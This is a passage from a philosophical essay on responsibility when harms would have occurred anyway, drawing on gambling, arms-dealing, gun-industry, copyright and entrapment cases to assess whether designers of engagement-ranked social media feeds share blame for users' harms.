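William Hill's defence makes two claims. The factual claim is that the customer, given his disposition, would have gambled elsewhere with the same result. The philosophical claim is that harming someone requires leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been. If both are true, William Hill did the customer no harm, however careless or greedy it was.

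Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but argues that someone equally qualified will take the job if he refuses. If acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences, it is hard to see why he should refuse. Glover thought such arguments could sometimes succeed, though less often than the people who use them suppose.

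Glover was more hostile to the related excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, plainly harming that person. The next week, every bowl holds a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that tiny harms count and that each bandit is responsible for his share.

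The bean example is a good reply to a platform that says one more angry post a day makes no difference to anybody, but it isn't a good reply to the scientist. A bandit who stays at home leaves his hundred beans in the bowls, but if the scientist refuses the job, someone else will do it. A reply on the scientist's own terms has to point to some other effect of his taking the job, such as his influence on colleagues who were also thinking of refusing, or the difference it makes that he is better at the work than his replacement.

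### Sooner, and perhaps more

Calvert was ruined by December 2006, and the judge thought that without William Hill's mistake it would have happened by the end of 2007. Without the mistake, then, he might have had money for up to another year. A pathological gambler might use that year to get treatment, or his wife or a friend might find out. Calvert's lawyers did not raise timing on appeal, so the court did not have to value the lost time. It would be odd to give it no value, since we hold killers responsible even though their victims would have died eventually.

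The two losses may also have differed in size. A man who loses his savings is better off than one who also loses what his friends lent him. In *The case of ‘losses in any event’* (Stiggelbout, 2010), a critique of the decision, Mark Stiggelbout calls for a careful comparison between what the claimant lost and what he would have lost otherwise. He criticises another lawyer, Jonathan Morgan, for treating Calvert like a night watchman who drank tea laced with arsenic and was negligently sent home by a hospital doctor, but would have died even with proper treatment. Stiggelbout objects that Morgan ignores the differences between the bets Calvert placed and the ones he might have placed.

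The standard of proof also hides some of the harm. Courts ask what would probably have happened, and Calvert's counsel had told the trial judge that Calvert was not claiming for a lost chance of avoiding ruin. Suppose a bookmaker carelessly ignores 1,000 requests for self-exclusion and all 1,000 customers are ruined, although each had only a 60% chance of being ruined elsewhere. About 400 of them would have escaped ruin if the bookmaker had honoured their requests. Yet with no mistake by any judge, every customer would lose in court, because each would more likely than not have been ruined anyway, and the bookmaker would pay nothing for the harm to those 400.

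### The cause that got there first

Even if rival bookmakers would have taken the same money on the same day, William Hill is the company that took it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one supplier acted while the others were only available. In the earlier example of two hunters, by contrast, both bullets hit the victim. William Hill's acceptance of the bets still counts as a cause of the loss, as an INUS condition in Mackie's sense, because no rival actually took them.

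Stiggelbout discusses an American case from 1932 that separates the cause of an injury from the amount owed for it. A boy lost his balance on a bridge and, as he began to fall, touched a live electric wire, which killed him. Most commentators hold that the current caused his death, but that the court should take the fall into account when deciding what the power company owed. Stiggelbout would treat losses like Calvert's in the same way, holding that the supplier caused them and that what would have happened otherwise affects only the damages owed.

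Blame does not shrink in the same proportion as damages. Someone who deliberately shot the boy as he fell would be a murderer, even if the boy had only two seconds left to live. Most people would judge a bookmaker who knowingly emptied an addict's account more harshly than one whose clerk forgot to fill in a form, even though the addict might have been just as poor a year later in both cases.

### When every supplier points to the others

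If two bookmakers each ignore a customer's request for self-exclusion, each can say that he would have lost the money to the other. If both excuses work, the customer can hold neither responsible, even though both were careless. Mr Justice Briggs saw this problem and said that the result would have been different if Calvert had arranged to exclude himself from every bookmaker separately, because one bookmaker cannot escape liability by pointing to another's negligence.

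This exception depends on whether the substitute would also have been doing wrong. A rival bookmaker could have taken Calvert's bets innocently if he had never heard of Calvert's problem, but not if he had promised to refuse them. For recommenders, this makes the defence circular. A company can defend itself by saying "our competitors rank by engagement too" only if its competitors are entitled to do so, which is what the critics dispute. If ranking by engagement is wrong, every company that does it is doing wrong, however many there are.

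In *Individual Responsibility for Carbon Emissions* (2015), Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call someone an overdeterminer of a harm if his conduct makes no apparent difference to it but is of a type that causes the harm because many people engage in it. The term fits drivers whose cars emit greenhouse gases, as well as ten platforms that all fill the same man's evenings with the same kind of post.

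An account of responsibility that begins from what many people do together does not cover every case. Rival bookmakers had not taken the bets that ruined Calvert, and the scientist's potential replacement has not been hired. Only one party acts in each of these cases, so the harm does not come from the combined conduct of a group. The account needs something more to deal with what others would have done.

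### Three ways to ask what difference a platform made

A platform that says its users "would have found the same material elsewhere" may mean only that the material was available elsewhere, which is usually true but proves little about what those users would have done. The judge in Calvert's case had strong evidence about what one particular man would do. Calvert had accounts with several bookmakers and sometimes delivered cash to betting shops in large sacks so that he could bet it by telephone. Someone that determined to bet will find another bookmaker, but reading whatever is at the top of a feed shows no such determination.

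Even if users would go elsewhere, "without us" can mean without the platform's ranking or without the platform at all. The aggrieved man from the earlier example sees 40 grievance posts a day on the ranked feed and would see 8 on a chronological one. Suppose he would do half his reading on a rival that still ranks if his platform stopped ranking, and all of it there if his platform did not exist.

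| Situation | Grievance posts he reads a day | Difference from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| This platform stops ranking, rivals continue | 24 | 16 fewer |
| This platform does not exist, rivals continue | 40 | none |
| All platforms stop ranking | 8 | 32 fewer |

In the top row, he reads 4 grievance posts among the 20 he sees on his old platform and 20 more on the rival. The company can truthfully say that he would have seen just as many if it had never existed, even though ranking accounts for 32 of the 40, as a critic could point out.

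William Hill's defence resembles the middle row, because the court asked what Calvert would have done with one bookmaker's telephone line closed and every other bookmaker open. That comparison was reasonable for a promise to close one line, but it is a poor test of a design. The top row is better for judging designers, who could have built a different feed, and it includes the readers they would lose. The bottom row shows what a law covering the whole industry might achieve, which no single company could. But a company that lobbies against such a law has little basis for complaining that its rivals leave it no choice.

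The comparison can also favour the company. If the man found the unranked feed dull and left for a rival that kept him reading longer, he might see 50 grievance posts a day instead of 40. A designer who foresaw this would have a reason to keep some ranking and change what it rewards. It would be a reason to keep the existing version only if every milder one also drove him away.

How much autoplay affected the student's night depends on what she would have done if the next video hadn't started by itself. If she would have opened another app, autoplay made little difference, but if she would have put the phone down, it made nearly all the difference. A company could estimate how often each happens by turning autoplay off for a random group of users and asking some of them to record what they watch elsewhere. It would need those records because its own data would show only that users had left,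 not whether they had switched to a rival or gone to bed.

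## The arms dealer: supplying someone who already means to do harm

An arms dealer sells ten thousand rifles to a dictator who is preparing to massacre a minority in his country. The dealer has nothing against the minority. He wants the money and would be just as happy if the rifles were never used. Unlike the bartender's and the bookmaker's customers, the dictator means to hurt people, and he decided to do so before he met the dealer. Most people would say that the dealer shares responsibility for the killings even though a rival might have sold the dictator the same rifles, but philosophers disagree about why.

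### Intention or foresight

The dealer is accused of complicity in a wrong that the dictator, the principal, commits. The main dispute is about what state of mind complicity requires. In his 2000 book on complicity, Christopher Kutz requires a "participatory intention". As Howard describes this view, someone who helps a wrongdoer in full knowledge of what he will do is still not complicit unless the two share a purpose. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, John Gardner and Larry May require less. On the account Howard draws from them, a person is complicit if he wrongly contributes to another's wrong, or risks doing so, and could have foreseen this. In May's version, the accomplice knew or should have known that he would advance the principal's intentions, whatever they were.

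Under Kutz's requirement, the dealer is not an accomplice, because he does not care whether anyone fires the rifles. Howard treats this as a reason to reject the requirement. A defender of Kutz could reply that the dealer is guilty of something else, such as recklessly endangering people, and that calling him an accomplice blurs the difference between him and a general who plans the massacre with the dictator. The two men do differ, but both can still be accomplices. The dealer knowingly supplied the rifles for the killings, so it would be strange to say that he had no part in them.

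The dealer's claim to be indifferent is also less convincing if he sells ammunition, because he depends on repeat orders and so needs the dictator to keep shooting. He may still want the orders and not the deaths, but he can't say he would be just as happy if nobody used what he sold.

The taxi driver in Howard's nightclub example is innocent under both accounts, since he neither intended the killing nor could have foreseen it. Howard uses the example against a stricter view, that anyone who causally contributes to a harm is complicit, even if they could not have foreseen it. If the passenger says on the way that he is going to the club to stab a man, and the driver carries on because he wants the fare, the driver is still innocent under Kutz's requirement but not under the foresight account. The two accounts therefore give different verdicts on people who know about the harm and don't care,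 including many commercial suppliers.

Being an accomplice does not determine how much blame a person deserves. Howard notes that a police officer who helps a petty thief is worse than the thief. He also thinks an aid organisation may be justified in bribing a warlord to reach people in need, even though the bribe helps the warlord buy bullets. The organisation is still complicit in the resulting deaths and owes the victims something.

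### Howard's argument about platforms

Howard applies the foresight account to social media, but he starts from the duty of rescue, which does not depend on complicity. Anyone who can save a drowning person without unreasonable sacrifice ought to do so, and companies, which he regards as agents, have the same duty. A platform that learns of a post endangering someone should therefore take it down. This duty would not require the platform to search for dangerous posts or redesign its software to slow their spread, just as a passer-by who has to pull a drowning child out of a pond does not have to hire lifeguards.

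Howard then argues that a platform is more than a passer-by, because it provides the place where the wrong happens. He compares it to a company that leaves its parking garage unlit, a landlord who does nothing about a tenant hiding trafficked children in his flat, and the Taliban, who let al-Qaeda plan attacks from Afghanistan. In his view, people who provide a space where others will foreseeably do wrong become complicit if they fail to take reasonable steps against it. For recommenders, it matters how much the host knows. The Taliban knew their guests, but a platform with 100 million users is usually closer to the garage company, which knows only that dark garages attract criminals.

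The duty is only to take reasonable steps, because a garage company that had to prevent every crime would have to close, and drivers would lose their parking. Gun makers that had to rule out every criminal use could not supply the police, but they could make bullets traceable to the buyer. Platforms could eliminate wrongful posts only by shutting down, and Howard thinks the public would lose too much. He expects platforms to look for such posts actively rather than just wait for complaints.

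Most of the argument then depends on what can reasonably be expected of the company, because a company that offers a general service acts wrongly in contributing to someone else's wrong only if it failed to take a step it should have taken. Someone who thinks engagement ranking is worth its drawbacks could accept Howard's whole theory and still deny that the designers are complicit. The theory does require a contributor to give up more than a bystander would have to, but it does not specify how much revenue, or how much of other users' enjoyment, designers should give up to prevent one assault.

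Howard holds that amplification makes the duty stricter, even if a post's larger audience is only a foreseeable by-product of ranking for engagement. He compares a platform that shows a wrongful post to more people to a vendor who sells a terrorist a larger weapon that can kill more people. When a reviewer asked whether it would be enough for platforms to stop promoting such posts, Howard answered that they should also remove them, because speech such as incitement to violence is wrong even when few people see it.

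The comparison with a weapon assumes that the speaker is doing something wrong. Suppose instead that the 40 grievance posts the man in the earlier example reads each day are accurate local news reports of crimes by immigrants, from 40 different towns, and that none of the reporters has wronged anyone. Howard's final step covers speech that becomes harmful only when software gathers and promotes a great deal of it. His examples include climate denial by people who have been misled, and thousands of critical comments directed at one person. If the platform had reason to expect the harm but the writers did not, the platform is the only wrongdoer. It is no longer an accomplice, because it has committed the wrong itself, using innocent people's material. Howard thinks it may be enough in such cases for the platform to show the posts to fewer people. This step fits the man's feed better than the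 comparison with a weapon, but it needs evidence that seeing so many of these posts does harm, and Howard presents the idea partly as a conjecture.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects that the large platforms have become public forums and therefore owe speakers the same neutrality a state does. If he is right, hiding the crime reports might itself be wrong. Howard replies that platforms already remove spam and sexual content without violating anyone's right to free speech, even though nearly everyone thinks a state should not punish such content. Platforms also cannot imprison people. In any case, neutrality gives little support to engagement ranking, because a ranked feed already favours some permitted posts over others.

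In a talk the following year, *The Ethics of Amplification* (2025), Howard argued that the main problem with engagement ranking is that platforms fail in their civic duty to help citizens develop and use their moral and civic capacities. To fulfil this duty, they would have to rank political content by a wider range of criteria. He rejected the common complaints that engagement ranking manipulates users, makes them worse off (for instance by wasting their time), or perpetuates the injustice of "surveillance capitalism", a critical name for business models built on personal data.

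This complaint could be right even if no user had attacked anyone. If it is right, the designers failed the 999,700 aggrieved users who hurt nobody as well as the few who did, and nobody has to prove what caused a particular assault. But it accounts less well for the victim's grievance, which is that someone stabbed him, not that his attacker had a poor civic education. It also does not cover the student, because her videos are not political and Howard sets aside complaints about wasted time. He does not list complicity among the views he rejects, so one can hold that platforms breach a civic duty and are sometimes accomplices too.

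### Selling to dealers who break the law

American courts have recently required more than foresight before holding a supplier liable for a customer's crimes. In 2021 Mexico sued seven US gun manufacturers and a distributor over the costs of gun violence. A 2005 federal law bars most lawsuits against the gun industry over crimes other people commit with its products. It makes an exception if a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers.

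According to the Congressional Research Service, Mexico said that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to control their distribution networks, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2024. It gave weight to Mexico's explicit allegation that the companies knew which dealers were making illegal sales, and it regarded the companies as willing participants in the supply chain.

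The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. It relied on two of its earlier rulings about aiding and abetting. In a 1943 case, it had held that a supplier must do more than know about a customer's crime. He must join "both mind and hand" in it, for example by giving the customer special treatment. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case about terrorists' use of social media, it had found the company's conduct too passive and indifferent to qualify. The Court thought the gun makers were more like Twitter. Mexico had not identified any particular criminal sale they had assisted, and its own complaint said they sold to rogue dealers on the same terms as to honest ones. Mexico had also accused the companies of doing too little to cut off the rogue dealers, but the Court considered this indifference rather than assistance. It did not count the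 companies' marketing as assistance either, because many law-abiding people bought the same guns.

Howe reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit* that Justice Jackson also wrote that Mexico had not identified the dealers who would be the principals. A charge of complicity is hard to assess without knowing whose wrongdoing the accomplice aided.

The case ended before a trial, so no court decided whether the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying traffickers. The Supreme Court was also applying a law that Congress had passed to protect the gun industry. The moral question can therefore have a different answer from the legal one. If a manufacturer knows that a dealer sells to traffickers and keeps supplying him, it is complicit on May's account, even if it charges him the same price as everyone else.

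Using one ranking formula for all users, which designers might also offer as a defence, is a different kind of equal treatment from selling everyone the same product. A gunmaker sells the same rifle to every dealer who pays, while the same formula gives one man 40 posts about immigrants and his neighbour 40 posts about football. If legal liability depended on special treatment, it would be unclear whether a feed that adapts to each user gives special treatment to all of them or to none.

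### Keeping a known pirate online

*Cox v. Sony*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2026, concerned a supplier with much more specific information. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its customers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a policy of 13 warnings and penalties that could end in disconnection. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that Cox cut off 32 customers for repeated infringement over those two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to infringement, because it had kept serving known infringers to avoid losing revenue.

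The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, and Cox had done neither.

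The decision did narrow the liability of suppliers who merely know that their customers are infringing. Ochoa explains that for more than 50 years, appeals courts had held people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, and that the majority appears to have abandoned that test. But the ruling is about copyright. In trademark law, the Supreme Court's test still covers a company that keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. The Court did not discuss that test in *Cox*, and Ochoa expects defendants to challenge it now. In *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, the law firm Knobbe Martens says the ruling may affect social media companies. A case about violence or compulsive use, however, would involve different law.

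Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. A company that sells a video recorder has no further dealings with the buyer and cannot know what he will copy, but an internet provider deals with its customers every month, so it can learn that one of them is infringing and decide whether to keep serving him. This criticism applies even more strongly to a platform, which chooses what to show the user every time he opens the app.

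A platform's income also depends more closely on what its users do than Cox's did. Cox charged a flat monthly fee, and the appeals court found that it would have earned the same if all its customers had stopped infringing. In *Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court treated the companies' advertising income, which rose with use of the software, as evidence of unlawful purpose. The Court also had evidence that the companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the courts had effectively shut down. An engagement-ranked feed also earns more when people use it more, but its designers profit from the man's reading, not from his attack, and they lose a user if he goes to prison.

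### The writer and the reader

The arms dealer comparison works best for the people who write the posts. Suppose a propagandist joins a platform because he already wants to turn people against immigrants. Ranking gives him a larger audience without changing what he means to do, much as an arms dealer gives a dictator more rifles.

Unlike the arms dealer's customer, the aggrieved man had no plan to attack anyone when he joined, although he already resented immigrants. The feed also did not give him a weapon. If it contributed to the attack, it did so by making him angrier or suggesting a target. May's wording fits this case badly because it refers to intentions the principal has, and the man did not yet have one. Howard's broader definition still applies, since someone can contribute to a wrong by supplying a motive for it.

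The man's lack of a prior intention to do harm does not help the designers much. Most people would blame someone who talks a friend into murder at least as much as someone who sells him the knife. The intervening-agent defence is also weaker for the designers, because the dictator had his own motive before he met the dealer, while the man's may have come partly from the feed. The designers' better argument is that their influence is harder to prove. A dictator without rifles plainly kills fewer people, while the effect of six months of posts on a man's motives is hard to measure.

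A closer comparison from the gun trade is a lawsuit over the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The victims' families alleged that the companies behind the rifle had promoted it for waging war and killing people. They argued that the gunman, who had dreamed as a child of joining the army, was especially susceptible to military advertising and chose this rifle over other available guns because of it. Connecticut's highest court let the suit proceed in 2019, the Congressional Research Service reports, and the manufacturer Remington settled for $73 million in 2022. Because Remington settled, no court decided whether the advertising had influenced him. The families' claim was about his choice of weapon, which is easier to link to an advertisement than his decision to kill.

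A feed also reaches the man more directly than a gun maker reaches a cartel. A gun may pass through a distributor, a dealer, someone who buys it for another person, and a smuggler before it is used in a crime. Of the guns from the United States that police recovered from crimes in Mexico, the known first buyer still had the gun at the time of the crime in only 0.1% of cases, according to US government data for 2017 to 2021. The posts in the man's feed came from other people, but the company's own software showed them to him.

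Complicity requires helping another person do wrong. The student wrongs nobody else, so the designers cannot be complicit in her case. If they wronged her, they did so directly.

### Knowing the rate but not the name

The arms dealer knows who his customer is and what the customer is about to do. Recommender designers might at best know a rate. In the earlier invented example, that rate was 300 attacks a year per million aggrieved users, compared with 100 on a chronological feed. Nobody would call a shopkeeper an accomplice for selling a kitchen knife to a customer with a 3 in 10,000 chance of stabbing someone.

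In *Cox*, Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox was not liable, but they would have applied the general law of aiding and abetting, which sometimes lets a court infer intent when someone acts despite knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow. Ochoa reports their example of a family home about which Cox had received three infringement notices. Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to infringe again over that connection, but not whether it would be a family member or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. The justices would not infer from this that Cox intended to help an unknown person. Recommender designers know even less about which user will attack someone, although with a million aggrieved users it is practically certain that at least one will.

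The gun makers also argued that if knowing that a small percentage of customers will commit crimes made a company an accomplice, the makers of kitchen knives, baseball bats and sports cars would be accomplices too. Howard's taxi driver could not have foreseen the killing, but a taxi firm that takes a million passengers a year to nightclubs can be fairly sure that a few of them will badly hurt someone. Like the knife makers, the firm is not an accomplice just because it knows this.

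The firm's excuse is that it cannot pick out the violent passengers, and that refusing everyone would leave the harmless ones stranded. Now suppose it learns that the free vodka in its cars doubles the number of assaults. It still does not know which passengers will become violent, but it can stop serving vodka to all of them. If it keeps serving vodka to attract customers, it shares responsibility for the additional assaults.

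A supplier therefore needs to know names when the only remedy is to refuse particular people, as with a rogue gun dealer or a household that shares music illegally. Cutting off the household would also have punished its innocent members. Designers can change a ranking formula without knowing who intends harm. Their ignorance is therefore a good answer to the complaint that they should have banned the man, but not to the complaint that they should have ranked posts differently. They can still argue that the change would be too great a burden, since all 100 million users would have to live with the new feed.

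Designers must also have known the rate, or have been able to find it out. Ochoa sets out some useful distinctions from patent law. Someone is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. He is reckless if he merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and negligent if he should have known of the risk but did not. Managers who cancel an experiment on their feed because they expect it to show that ranking adds to violence are wilfully blind. Managers who never thought of running one may be negligent. When a company is accused of encouraging others to infringe a patent, only wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, whereas May's "should have known" includes negligence. The negligent managers deserve less blame, but if their company tests how small changes to its feed affect clicks, it has a weak excuse for never testing for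 other effects.

Even if designers knew the rate and ignored an easy alternative, "accomplice" is probably the wrong word for them. Nobody can say which of the 300 attacks would have happened anyway. This does not matter on Howard's definition, because risking a contribution is enough for complicity, but that definition also makes the designers complicit in attacks to which they contributed nothing. It seems more accurate to say that they wrongly exposed the public to about 200 additional attacks a year. That charge does not require showing that the designers shared the attackers' purpose or identifying which attackers they helped.

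It is less useful to a particular victim who wants to know whether the company owes him anything. On the earlier assumptions, each attack has a two in three chance of being one the ranking added, so a court that asked only whether the ranking probably made the difference would find for all 300 victims. If the fair comparison were instead the milder ranked feed, with 200 attacks, the chance would fall to one in three, and the court would find for none of them.

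## The undercover officer: telling a prior disposition from one that was produced

The man in the earlier example resented immigrants before he joined the platform, but after six months on a ranked feed it is hard to say how much of his anger he brought with him. Criminal courts face a similar difficulty when an undercover officer suggests a crime to someone and then arrests him for committing it. The officer says the suspect was ready to break the law and needed only an opportunity, while the suspect says he would never have done it if the officer had left him alone. If an American court accepts this as entrapment, the defendant goes free.

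*Entrapment and Manipulation* (Haeg, 2022) describes a case in which an officer posing as a drug dealer at a university party asks a guest to deliver drugs to a house down the street. The guest declines, but the officer keeps pressing him and says he is too busy to go himself. The guest eventually agrees, and other officers arrest him at the house.

### Two tests for entrapment

American courts use two tests for entrapment. According to Colquitt's *Rethinking Entrapment* (2004), most jurisdictions used the subjective test, under which the court considers whether the defendant was predisposed to commit this type of crime. *The Possible World Defense* (Blog of the APA, 2019) points out that under this test, a sting's legitimacy depends on the target's mind and not on police tactics. A judge or jury has to decide whether the target would have committed the crime without any inducement.

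The objective test concerns the conduct of the police instead. The Supreme Court of California asks whether it was "likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the offense". *Chapter 55*, a legal guide from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, quotes the state's jury instruction, which tells jurors not to consider whether the defendant was predisposed. The idea goes back to a minority of US Supreme Court justices. The court in *State v. Pfister* explains that Justices Roberts and Frankfurter thought the defence existed because some government methods were intolerable, whatever the defendant was like.

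The tests can give different results. Suppose an undercover officer offers a professional drug dealer a million dollars for a single gram. The dealer was already disposed to sell drugs, but the offer might tempt almost anyone. Most people would refuse to carry a parcel of drugs even if an officer asked them twice, but an unusually obliging man might agree without any prior disposition to commit drug crimes.

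The subjective test also combines the question of whether someone was predisposed to commit a crime with the question of whether he would have committed it without the officer. These can have different answers. A man who would buy drugs from anyone who offered them may live in a village without a dealer, so he is predisposed to buy drugs but would never have bought any without the officer.

### Twenty-six months of letters

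The U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) concerned a disposition that the government may have produced. In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old veteran who farmed in Nebraska, ordered two magazines from a California bookshop. They contained photographs of naked boys, although he testified that he had expected pictures of men aged 18 or older. The magazines were legal at the time, but within three months Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by mail, and postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the shop's mailing list.

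From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson through five invented organisations and an invented pen pal. On a questionnaire from the first organisation, he expressed some interest in sexual material about children but said he opposed paedophilia. Another organisation claimed to be lobbying against laws that restricted sexual freedom, and said it would fund this by selling items from a catalogue. The pen pal was a postal employee who used "mirroring", professing whatever interests the other person had. Jacobson told him that he liked men in their late teens and early twenties, and stopped writing after two letters.

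By March 1987 the government still had no evidence that Jacobson had ever intentionally possessed child pornography. The Customs Service then sent him a brochure advertising some. He placed an order that never arrived. The Postal Service, posing as a foreign trading company, wrote to him complaining of "hysterical nonsense" about pornography, and later sent him a catalogue. He ordered a magazine from it and was arrested soon after it arrived. In his house, investigators found the two old magazines and the government's own mailings, but nothing else to suggest that he collected such material.

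A jury convicted Jacobson and an appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed it five to four. Justice White, writing for the majority, accepted that Jacobson was predisposed to break the law by the time he ordered the magazine. But the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was predisposed before the government first approached him, and that his predisposition was "not the product of the attention" the government had given him since.

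White thought that the 1984 purchase proved little, because it was legal and showed at most a general inclination that a person could satisfy in many lawful ways. Most people also obey laws they dislike. Jacobson's answers to the letters showed his tastes and political opinions, but not that he was ready to commit this crime. He showed that readiness only when he placed his orders, after the government had spent two and a half years telling him that he had, or ought to have, a right to such material. White added that the defence would probably have failed if agents had simply offered Jacobson the material and he had promptly bought it.

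Justice O'Connor, in dissent, noted that the government had offered Jacobson illegal material only twice. He ordered it both times and wrote each time that he might order more. Nobody had begged him or played on his friendship, as agents had in earlier entrapment cases, and he could have thrown the letters away. The questionnaires also had a sensible purpose, because an unsolicited catalogue might shock a stranger with no interest in the material. She thought courts should assess a defendant's disposition when an agent first suggests a crime. Otherwise a man who took a bribe could claim that hearing the amount offered had made him corruptible.

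O'Connor was right that a questionnaire can reveal an interest without creating it, and the majority held only that the prosecution had failed to rule out that the letters had changed Jacobson. But her proposed date for assessing his disposition would count any change the earlier letters had caused in him as his own disposition. If two years of letters can change a person, his behaviour afterwards is poor evidence of his original disposition.

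The U.S. Department of Justice's *646. Recent Entrapment Cases* treats the facts of *Jacobson* as unusual enough to distinguish it from most other cases. For a recommender, however, prolonged contact before the act is normal. At 40 posts a day, the aggrieved man would have seen about 7,200 grievance posts in six months.

### Wronging the person who gives in

The guest at the party seems as guilty as someone who ran the same errand for a real dealer, and the real dealer's persuasion would be no excuse. Yet most people think it wrong to punish the guest fully. Haeg reports that some philosophers resolve this by arguing that the pressure of entrapment always reduces a person's responsibility. He replies that it need not, since otherwise anyone who let a friend talk them into a crime would have a partial excuse.

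Jeffrey Howard, whose account of complicity appeared in the previous section, offered an explanation in *Moral Subversion and Structural Entrapment* (2016) under which the guest is still guilty. As Stanhope (2019) sets out the argument in *Against Jeffrey Howard on Entrapment*, people have a capacity to reason about right and wrong and to act on their conclusions. Howard thinks this capacity is valuable largely because it enables people to act rightly, so respecting it means supporting its successful use. Someone who foreseeably makes it more likely that another person will culpably do wrong fails to show this respect, and therefore wrongs that person as well as any victim.

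On this view, if one man encourages another to kidnap a woman, both men wrong her, and the man who encouraged the kidnapping also wrongs the kidnapper. The kidnapper can be fully responsible and still have a complaint against him. Howard makes an exception for people who are exercising a right. For example, a woman does not wrong potential attackers by walking through a neighbourhood where her skin colour makes an assault on her more likely.

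Howard applies the same reasoning to governments. Poor schools, scarce jobs and permissive gun laws foreseeably lead some citizens to join criminal gangs, even though no official wants them to or has singled them out. A recommender resembles this "structural entrapment" more closely than it resembles an undercover operation.

The main objection is that free agents are responsible for their choices, including bad ones. Stanhope agrees that we should respect people's capacity for moral reasoning, but denies that this means steering them towards the right answer. Liberals usually oppose paternalism because they value people deciding for themselves how to live, even when they decide badly. Stanhope thinks the same holds for decisions about how to treat others. Respect would then require giving people the basic conditions for moral reasoning, such as enough sleep, a decent education and freedom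 from indoctrination.

If Stanhope is right, the aggrieved man may have no complaint against the designers merely for making him more likely to do wrong. But the stranger he attacked may still have one, because Stanhope accepts that someone who culpably encourages a crime wrongs its victim. The objection therefore does little to protect the designers from the stranger's complaint, which is the more serious one. A feed that kept a man awake every night reading propaganda might fail even Stanhope's modest standard.

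In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that someone can be fully blameworthy for another person's free act if she intentionally creates the conditions for it in a way that causes it. This answers a stronger version of the objection, that if the man is responsible for the attack, no one else can be. Two people can each be fully to blame for one crime, so blaming the man more does not require blaming the designers less. However, Blomberg's argument does not cover designers who never intended an attack, while Howard's requires only that they could foresee a greater risk.

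Howard's duty does not cover the student either, because staying up late wrongs nobody else. She might claim that the designers failed to respect a different capacity, her ability to decide what is good for her and pursue it. The designers could reply that watching videos until three in the morning was her decision.

### What six months of clicks can prove

The feed may have partly caused the man's clicks, so a designer who cites them to show what he was like before he used it is relying on the kind of evidence that the majority rejected in *Jacobson*.

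In the first section's example, all of the man's clicks on the ranked feed are on grievance posts, but only 27% would be on the chronological feed, even though his tastes are the same. Anyone who saw only his clicks on the ranked feed would think he cared about nothing else.

The company can correct for this by dividing his clicks on grievance posts by the number of grievance posts it showed him, which gives 12% on both feeds. But if that rate rises to 18% after six months, the posts may have made him angrier, or his savings may have run out. The company can't tell which from his record alone.

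Better evidence would come from his first few days, before the software had learned much about him, or from what he searched for without prompting. The company could also compare him with similar users randomly assigned to another feed, or measure attitudes separately from viewing, as some studies of extremist videos do. A man who searches for a violent group by name on his first evening resembles the ready buyer described in White's opinion. If he first hears of the group from a recommendation in month five, his interest is much weaker evidence of a prior disposition.

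Even good early evidence may show only a general inclination. Clicking on reports of crimes by immigrants is legal and common, and very few people who do it attack anyone. Proof that the man arrived with a grievance therefore doesn't show that he arrived ready to stab someone. The defence that "he was like that already" often uses evidence of the grievance to suggest that he was also ready to attack.

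The same rule applies to the critics, who cannot cite his clicks in month six as proof that the feed made him angry, because he may have been just as angry when he joined. A criminal court resolves such doubts in the defendant's favour, but a moral argument about designers has no agreed burden of proof. There is a good case for expecting the company to produce the evidence, since it chose the ranking, keeps the records and can run the experiment.

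O'Connor's worry also applies here. Jacobson's first contact with the government can be dated, but most people who join a platform have already spent years on other ranked feeds. If any earlier influence meant that a disposition wasn't a person's own, almost nobody would have one of their own. To judge one company, it makes more sense to ask what the man was like when he joined its platform, even if a rival's feed helped to make him that way.

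The objective test would be too lenient on the designers because it considers only how ordinary people would respond, and so misses harm that depends on an unusual disposition. In the earlier invented figures, ranking raises the risk of violence only among people with a strong grievance. The feed would not induce an ordinary law-abiding person to attack anyone, so it would pass the test while adding 200 attacks a year.

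### Whether the tendency is still the user's own

Even if the company's experiments showed that the feed had produced much of the man's anger, he might still be right to call the anger his own. Brown's (2025) account of authenticity in *Recommended Selves* helps to explain why. Part of being true to oneself, on this account, is acting on desires one endorses on reflection, an idea Brown takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Another part is understanding oneself.

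Brown accepts that other people help to form our desires. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and realises she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. The wish is still hers, even though the colleague's question helped to produce it.

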